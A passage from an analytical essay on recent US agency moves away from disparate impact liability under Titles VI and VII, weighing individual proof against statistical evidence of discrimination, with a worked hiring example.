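Agencies have also stopped treating unequal results alone as a violation. In a December 2025 rule, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law on federally funded programmes. The department argued that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination and that liability for unequal effects pushes organizations to make decisions by race. It quoted a presidential order promising that people will be "treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group".

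Outcome data can still be evidence of intent. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed courts to consider unequal effects alongside other signs of discriminatory purpose. The department itself relied partly on admission rates when it accused medical and law schools of discrimination in 2026.

The Education Department followed in July 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the standard had mattered most in school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often than others. The department said the old rule had forced schools into racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit.

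A pupil suspended for defiance usually can't prove that a classmate of another race got only a warning for the same thing, although a school's records might show a pattern. But the records alone can't show whether pupils behaved alike, and a head teacher who responds only to the totals may leave some disruptive pupils unpunished because of their race.

The Office of Legal Counsel applied a similar argument to employment in its June 2026 opinion, which would keep disparate impact under Title VII only as a way of detecting probable intent. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and even blind auditions are related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a particular practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The opinion cites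 *Teamsters* to support accepting statistics as evidence of intent, where the Court considered them alongside personal experiences.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a reply that a group of former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They pointed out that Title VII has always forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which covers more than motives. They also criticized the opinion for relying heavily on a 2009 concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and for offering no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions.

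The opinion has one real example, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which Scalia wrote that concurrence. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had outscored others and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had earned promotion. One case proves the pressure exists, but not how often employers give in to it.

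The opinion is advice within the executive branch and, as Husch Blackwell stresses, doesn't bind any court. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court expressly left its constitutionality undecided in *Ricci*. The opinion also doesn't cover the age discrimination law, so it doesn't affect claims like those of the workers over fifty.

The EEOC has continued in the same direction, withdrawing its guidance on affirmative action in June 2026 and, in October, its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. The commission said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response.

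### Individual proof and harms visible only in totals

The best argument for individual proof is that people gain or lose by each decision. The New Haven firefighters had studied for the exam, some at considerable expense, and the city denied them promotion because of the overall results by race. Requiring proof about individuals also protects an employer from paying for a gap it didn't cause and directs compensation to people who lost something.

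Some discrimination can't be proved in any individual case. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 equally qualified applications from each of two groups and hires 10% of one group and 8% of the other. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The disfavoured group has lost 200 jobs, but each of its 9,200 rejected applicants has only about a 2% chance of having lost a job to discrimination. If each must show that discrimination was more likely than not the cause, all 9,200 will fail, and the employer will pay nothing.

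Compensating all 9,200 in full would be just as wrong, since 9,000 of them would have been rejected anyway. If each lost job was worth $46,000, a court could divide the $9.2 million equally among the 9,200, giving them $1,000 each. The employer would pay for the harm it did, which would give it a reason to stop. But the 200 people who lost jobs would get far too little, and the Court rejected a similar formula in *Wal-Mart*. A court order to change the hiring process avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to identify the 200.

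An investigator also needs totals to know where to look for individual cases. Losing some of those totals is one drawback of the EEOC's vote in December 2026 to stop collecting employers' workforce reports. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the reports seldom proved discrimination but were among the first things investigators examined. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, said that losing them would slow enforcement. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the agency can still demand such data during an investigation, and that some companies had used their data to favour women and minorities in hiring.

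In the same week, the EEOC stopped hearing group complaints from federal employees, who must now take them to court. The agency said it was too small to handle large group complaints well.

If an agency relies on complaints to decide which employers to investigate, it will miss much of the ambiguous treatment that the women in Doering and colleagues' experiment were less inclined to report. It will also be less likely to notice the hidden diversity targets that worry Lucas. A White man who loses a promotion because of such a target sees only his own rejection. Like the applicant with the disfavoured name, he would need figures on the other candidates to know whether it was part of a pattern.
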